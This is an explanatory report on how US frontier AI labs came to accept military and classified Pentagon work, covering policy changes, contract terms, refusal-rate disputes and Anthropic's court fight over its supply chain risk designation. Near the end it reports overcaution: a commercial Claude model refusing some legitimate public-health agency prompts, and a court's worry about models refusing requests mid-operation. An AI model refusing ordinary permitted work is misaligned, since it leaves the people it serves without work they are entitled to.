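# Frontier AI Labs and the National Security State

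## How did AI labs that refused military work come to accept it?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI. At the start of 2024 OpenAI still banned military use of its models, and Google still promised not to build AI for weapons. By May 2026 both companies, along with xAI, had agreed to let the US military use their models on classified networks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Anthropic had reached those networks earlier and had since broken with the Pentagon over terms. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.)

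There are three ways to read the relationship between the labs and the state. Under state control, the government decides what the labs build and how agencies use it, whether or not it owns them. Under corporate capture, the firms steer public policy and spending towards their own interests. In a fused arrangement, labs and security agencies share staff, information and interests so closely that neither clearly directs the other. The reasons the labs changed course help show which reading fits. The change would favour state control if the labs gave way under government pressure, but not if they sought out military customers themselves.

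AI labs limit what customers may do with their models mainly through published usage policies. A lab can rewrite its own policy at any time or make exceptions by contract. Much of the shift towards military work happened through such edits and exceptions.

### Google's refusal in 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 and not be renewed, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

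That same month Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technologies meant chiefly to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But in the same document it committed to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. According to Fortune (2018), it did so partly because it was unsure the work would fit its principles and partly because it disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one bidder.

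Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has mainly served government and defence customers, took over the work, as Lazzaro (2024) noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

### OpenAI's edit of January 10, 2024

OpenAI started with the broader ban. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The new policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. This kept the ban on weapons but removed the ban on military use as such. The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Company spokesperson Niko Felix told the outlet that armed forces, like everyone else, still could not use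 the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2025), the company described that day's update only as making the rules "clearer" and adding guidance for specific services. The update was indeed a larger rewrite, which sorted the prohibitions into three lists and added rules for customised chatbots (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*).

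When reporters asked, OpenAI gave a more specific reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to Naval Technology's *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, a spokesperson said it was unclear whether the old wording on "military" uses allowed this work.

Critics thought the new wording was too vague to rely on. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, argued that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much warfare is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned how OpenAI meant to enforce the policy. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the company to support military operations while avoiding weapons, narrowly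 defined. She called that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command system around it.

The DARPA project plausibly explains why OpenAI changed its policy, but not why it changed so much of it, because OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. The old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper, though. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and by early 2024 military staff already appeared to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

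Suchman's forecast has held up well. OpenAI introduced new principles for this work on July 8, 2026, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and any use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but they do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with targeting.

### How Claude reached classified networks

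To serve secret networks, a lab needs accredited computing systems as well as a policy that allows the work. The Pentagon grades computing environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified material up to one level below top secret, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Few companies hold IL6 accreditation, so those that had already mastered government contracting had a head start, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* reported. A young lab could gain access by working through one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 took this route in August 2024 through a partnership between Microsoft and Palantir that Lazzaro described.

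On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a similar arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, the software in which officials would use Claude, and the IL6 environment that housed it. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its managed service for running AI models. The companies expected their customers, US intelligence and defence agencies, to use Claude to process large volumes of data, spot patterns, review documents and inform urgent decisions, which officials would still make. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had an interest in the deal beyond selling cloud services.

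Anthropic had prepared its rules months before. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 that year, banned ordinary customers from using its models for weapons work or for tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications". It also let Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers if the company judged the remaining safeguards adequate. Under the exceptions described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity. Every other restriction stayed, including those on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety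 Level 2, a lower level on Anthropic's own scale of model risk.

OpenAI opened its models to military customers by deleting a rule for everybody, while Anthropic kept its public rule and made exceptions for customers it chose. Anthropic's actual terms were therefore in contracts that outsiders could not read, and customers could negotiate for looser limits. The break of 2026 grew out of such a negotiation. When Anthropic announced a direct contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, it could report that Claude was part of mission workflows on classified networks and that agencies were using Claude Gov, a line of models it had built for national security customers.

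### The other labs follow

Meta accepted military work in the same month as Anthropic. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models. He named 14 partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to digest aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other firms, was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Gizmodo's *Meta wants you to know it really loves America* pointed out that this departed from Meta's own acceptable use policy. Meta was granting permission more than access, since anyone with a copy of Llama could already do more or less what they liked with it. Meta later extended the offer abroad in *Strengthening US National Security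 by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), where it also described wearable devices for soldiers that it was developing with Anduril, a defence technology company.

Anduril also partnered with OpenAI. On December 4, 2024, the two companies announced joint work on defences against drones in *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). They planned to train OpenAI models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the models could pull together urgent information and reduce the workload of human operators. The purpose was defensive, and none of the listed tasks was to fire at anything. But the systems exist to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats", and OpenAI still prohibited the development of weapons. Suchman had predicted an arrangement close to this one eleven months earlier.

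Google was the last of these labs to change its policy. On February 4, 2025, it replaced its list of applications it would not pursue with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported. In the accompanying post, *Responsible AI*, Google committed to weighing whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 principles had included a similar test for harmful technologies in general, along with separate bans on weapons and abusive surveillance that the 2025 revision removed.

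### Why they changed

The companies give two reasons for the change, competition with China and the duty of democracies to lead in AI. Clegg argued that the world will settle on an open-source standard for AI whether or not the United States takes part, and that an American standard is better than a Chinese one. Anduril and OpenAI warned that the United States could lose the technological lead its security depends on. OpenAI (2024) said on October 24 that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights, and Google used almost the same words four months later.

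These beliefs may well be sincere, but they do not match the order of events very closely. OpenAI dropped its military ban nine months before it made its statement, and it gave the much narrower DARPA explanation for that change. The argument also does not determine which limits a lab must drop. A lab can believe that democracies need the best tools and still refuse to build weapons, as Google did for seven years while helping armed forces in other ways.

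None of the companies gave revenue as a reason in these announcements, but outsiders did, based on circumstantial evidence. Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI had teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private firms, and had hired Palantir's former head of information security. The same article counted 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. These are small compared with the $10 billion contract that Google passed up in 2018. If the labs were motivated by money, it was probably money they expected to earn later.

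Pressure from rivals is easier to see in the labs' later decisions than in their earlier ones. Nolan observed that by 2026 Google could defend its classified deal by pointing to those of OpenAI, xAI and others. OpenAI could not make that defense in January 2024, when it moved first among these labs. Demand from Washington also grew that year. In October, the White House issued a memorandum meant to "catalyze needed change" in the government's approach to AI and national security. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their terms by then, and there is no sign that anyone had forced them. At least in this early period, the labs appear to have been seeking the government's business.

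Resistance inside the companies had meanwhile become easier to ignore. Google DeepMind staff signed a letter against military work in the summer of 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), but Google dropped its pledge anyway. The 2026 letter against Google's classified deal drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs for the weaker opposition, and told Fortune that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise. This helps to explain how management was able to change course, but doesn't explain its motives.

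### Outside the United States

France offers a partial parallel. In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a cooperation protocol between AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, and Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own large models. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement, overseen by AMIAD, opens Mistral's models to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral's own *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) says the company is to adapt models to defence data and that the joint research extends to robotics and embedded systems.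 The models run on France's own infrastructure, which gives the state more control than Washington had in 2024, when Claude reached American agencies through Palantir and Amazon. But neither Mistral nor the ministry presented the agreement as the end of an earlier ban, so it is much weaker evidence that labs outside the United States have reversed a refusal of military work than that armed forces there want frontier models from a domestic supplier.

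## What do the Pentagon contracts require of each side?

Claude and GPT-4 reached classified networks in 2024 through deals with other companies. The Pentagon then contracted with the labs themselves. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending can be far lower. The awards were prototype agreements, which let the Pentagon develop and test a new capability under lighter rules than ordinary procurement. CDAO wanted "agentic" workflows, in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, for warfighting, intelligence and administration.

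### What passes each way

The announcement gave few details. The Intercept published more in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The labs agreed to provide their best language models and to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

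All four agreements also provide for information sharing. The Pentagon may give the labs datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs comment on those plans, advise on AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics, in classified and unclassified sessions.

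Engineers and policy experts from each company join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real-world situations. The labs also forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise", an arrangement critics consider a conflict of interest. The contracts describe the purpose of these exchanges as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so what a lab learns from the military can shape what it builds.

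Customers buying ordinary software don't usually brief the vendor on their enemies or ask for help with their strategy. These provisions fit a fused arrangement better than a plain sale, although they record only what the parties promised to exchange, not how much they exchanged.

Much of the contract paperwork is still secret. The Intercept described many of the documents as heavily redacted. The Pentagon expanded the projects over time and blacked out its descriptions of the added work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. By September, its contract with OpenAI was the only one it had released for deployment on classified networks.

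### How much the money matters

A $200 million ceiling over two years averages $25 million a quarter. Anthropic reported in a November 2026 securities filing that its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million at an even pace, the agreement would have supplied about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the 2025 quarter and about 0.15% in the 2026 quarter.

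Anthropic could therefore afford to lose this contract, and the contract payments alone gave the Pentagon little leverage over it. But Anthropic couldn't necessarily ignore the government, because this calculation leaves out sales through Palantir and Amazon, sales to other agencies and any larger contracts that might have followed. It also leaves out private customers that do Pentagon work and might have to drop a supplier the government had blacklisted.

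The calculation also does not measure how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. A Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the military was using Claude in operations against Iran in spring 2026, and that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace it.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

Anthropic's earlier terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to a letter by Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who has asked the Pentagon for its AI contracts. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out to end such limits on January 9, 2026, when he wrote in his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put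 "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

A lab's usage policy can forbid uses that are legal, whereas a contract that allows "any lawful use", or in some cases "all lawful purposes", makes the law the only limit. In practice, the Pentagon makes the first judgment about what the law allows.

Hegseth also told CDAO to get new models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion in future purchases. A lab that wants a contract must keep delivering its latest models for as long as the contract lasts, and the Pentagon has little time to test each one. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any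 requirement not set by statute.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expected these rules to clash with commercial safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies. It suggested that companies might have to consider separate products for the military.

### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, just as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were failing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The next day the company published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and argued that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named three red lines, or uses it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and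 high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The agreement begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI thus accepted the standard that Hegseth had set in January. OpenAI's protections have to come from how it deploys the models and from narrower clauses on particular uses.

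**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and does not supply them for edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less so for other systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. In the Iran war, it adds, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. A model in a data centre could carry out those steps.

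OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that it runs around a deployed model. Classifiers are programs that detect forbidden uses, and OpenAI expects them to let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. The safety stack could be a stronger protection than the contract wording because it does not depend on how the Pentagon reads the law. But the published extracts do not settle what happens if OpenAI's system blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. The answer may be in the contract's "System Oversight" section, which the Pentagon redacted in full in the copy The Intercept received.

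OpenAI presents its security-cleared staff as another safeguard, with engineers working alongside the government and safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". But under the contract that The Intercept obtained, the engineers' job is to help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Engineers there could notice misuse, but they are also there to help the customer's project succeed.

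**Surveillance.** The original wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing surveillance law, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including tracking them through commercially purchased personal data. This is a gain because, as Warren noted, the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. But the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it is unclear how it affects information about Americans that analysts gather while pursuing someone else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

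If the Pentagon breaks these terms, OpenAI can terminate the contract. The company mentioned no lesser remedy.

### Testing the autonomous weapons clause

Under the published wording, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The scope of this ban depends on what those other rules require.

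No US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, according to Warren. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that they pass realistic testing.

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select its own targets, but a person can stop it.

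Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then tell Congress.

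The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. People must decide how, when, where and why to use such a weapon, but "human judgment" does not mean they must control it manually. The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

An example from Just Security helps to test the clause. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, so the swarm must search for them one by one. Suppose an OpenAI model in a data centre is directing the drones.

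The swarm might still count as semi-autonomous, because a commander selected the formation. In that case it needs no senior review. If searching for individual tanks makes it autonomous, senior officials must have approved the system in advance. Either way, the directive does not require an operator to approve each strike. The clause depends on the directive requiring human control at the moment of attack, so it would not stop the swarm.

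OpenAI could reply that "human control" in its contract means the same as "human judgment" in the directive. The clause would then apply to every weapon the directive covers, but any weapon that complied with the directive would also comply with the clause. On both readings, the contract adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules beyond giving OpenAI grounds to terminate if the Pentagon breaks them. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on its safety stack to keep its technology out of such a swarm.

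The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of an update.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen its terms. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing and verification, but the sentence on directing autonomous weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date. Another part of the contract may fix the date for both. Even then, the contract would preserve the 2023 rules, which already allow autonomous weapons that pass review.

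### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The value of OpenAI's safety stack depends partly on how often its models refuse military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates".

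The document is an updated version of the 2025 prototype agreement, labelled P00003. A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded version with the same label. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the Pentagon had marked none of the released documents as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon later confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version.

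Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. The lawyer said days later that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company "has never agreed" to such a requirement. A Pentagon spokesperson made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

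Neither party gave The Intercept the version it says they signed. The February 6 paper shows that they agreed to something called P00003, but not which text they agreed to. The classified agreement of February 27 has the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon redacted everything beneath it. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the language. Khlaaf, the AI safety specialist who criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that refuses less often while OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring stay in place.

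### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approvals cover secret-level networks, known as Impact Level 6 (IL6), and IL7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been irresponsible to rely on a single partner.

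The announcement overstated how much was new or ready. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its part was the agreement it had already made public (*Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, 2026). OpenAI's tools were not yet running on classified networks, according to the Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives. Some of the other companies were still settling details.

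The Pentagon said the contracts permit "lawful operational use" but did not publish them. Known details of the individual terms come mostly from unnamed sources and suggest that the companies accepted different conditions. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement told Bloomberg that the company agreed not to apply any usage policy or model licence that would restrict the Pentagon beyond US law and constitutional authority. The agreement allows use in developing autonomous weapons. It includes a commitment to Americans' civil liberties, but no clear way to monitor whether the Pentagon keeps to it.

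Google agreed to "all lawful use" in late April, a source confirmed to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google must also adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to The Information, which broke the story, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Tom's Hardware quotes language stating that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The same agreement gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google had not confirmed these specific terms, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. If the reports are right, Google has stated much the same limits as OpenAI but given up more of the technical means to enforce them.

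At least one of the agreements calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, a person familiar with it told the Associated Press, which did not name the company. The Pentagon has not said when each company's models would become available on the classified networks, or how much, if anything, it is paying for them.

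## What can the government do when a lab refuses its terms?

Four labs signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. Only one of them, Anthropic, refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The government could have simply bought from other labs, but it declared Anthropic a danger to national security. Federal courts have since split over whether the government had the power to do so.

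### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial models in unclassified work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, reconstructed the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

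Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans on different grounds in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but not his objection to surveillance.

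Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The Pentagon had also accepted the bans for two years, and in that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decide what it sells. Former national security officials told a judge that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses and the Pentagon may refuse to buy them, according to MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026). Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

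The Pentagon's best argument is that a military cannot let a supplier decide its operations. Someone has to interpret a term like "mass surveillance", and during an operation there may be no time to ask the supplier. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

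Under both arguments, the Pentagon can still buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond choosing another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government couldn't do without it.

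Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the declaration would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude for anyone.

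The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

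### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through technology suppliers. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, build harmful functions into it or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in a federal trial court in California.

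The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives agency heads a similar power to exclude suppliers, but its definition of a supply chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

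In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The government had by then dropped much of its original case. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining arguments were that Anthropic might tamper with a future version and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

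Lin held that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had worked with the restrictions for two years without raising a supply chain concern. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, made the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

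Lin rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all. She found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and left the wording to a separate order. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

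In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25, the court ruled 2-1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

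Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her finding that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

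The majority's concern is easier to understand if "shutting down" includes refusing a request. A model can refuse because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But any lab's model can refuse, and the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it, so the risk of refusals does little to explain why Anthropic needed a special designation.

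Both courts could be right about the statutes, since Anthropic might count as "any person" without being "an adversary". Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, and it is hard to see how only one could have been retaliation.

### The restrictions that remain

The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems, and its contractors cannot use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude, and contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

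Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using them entirely. The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

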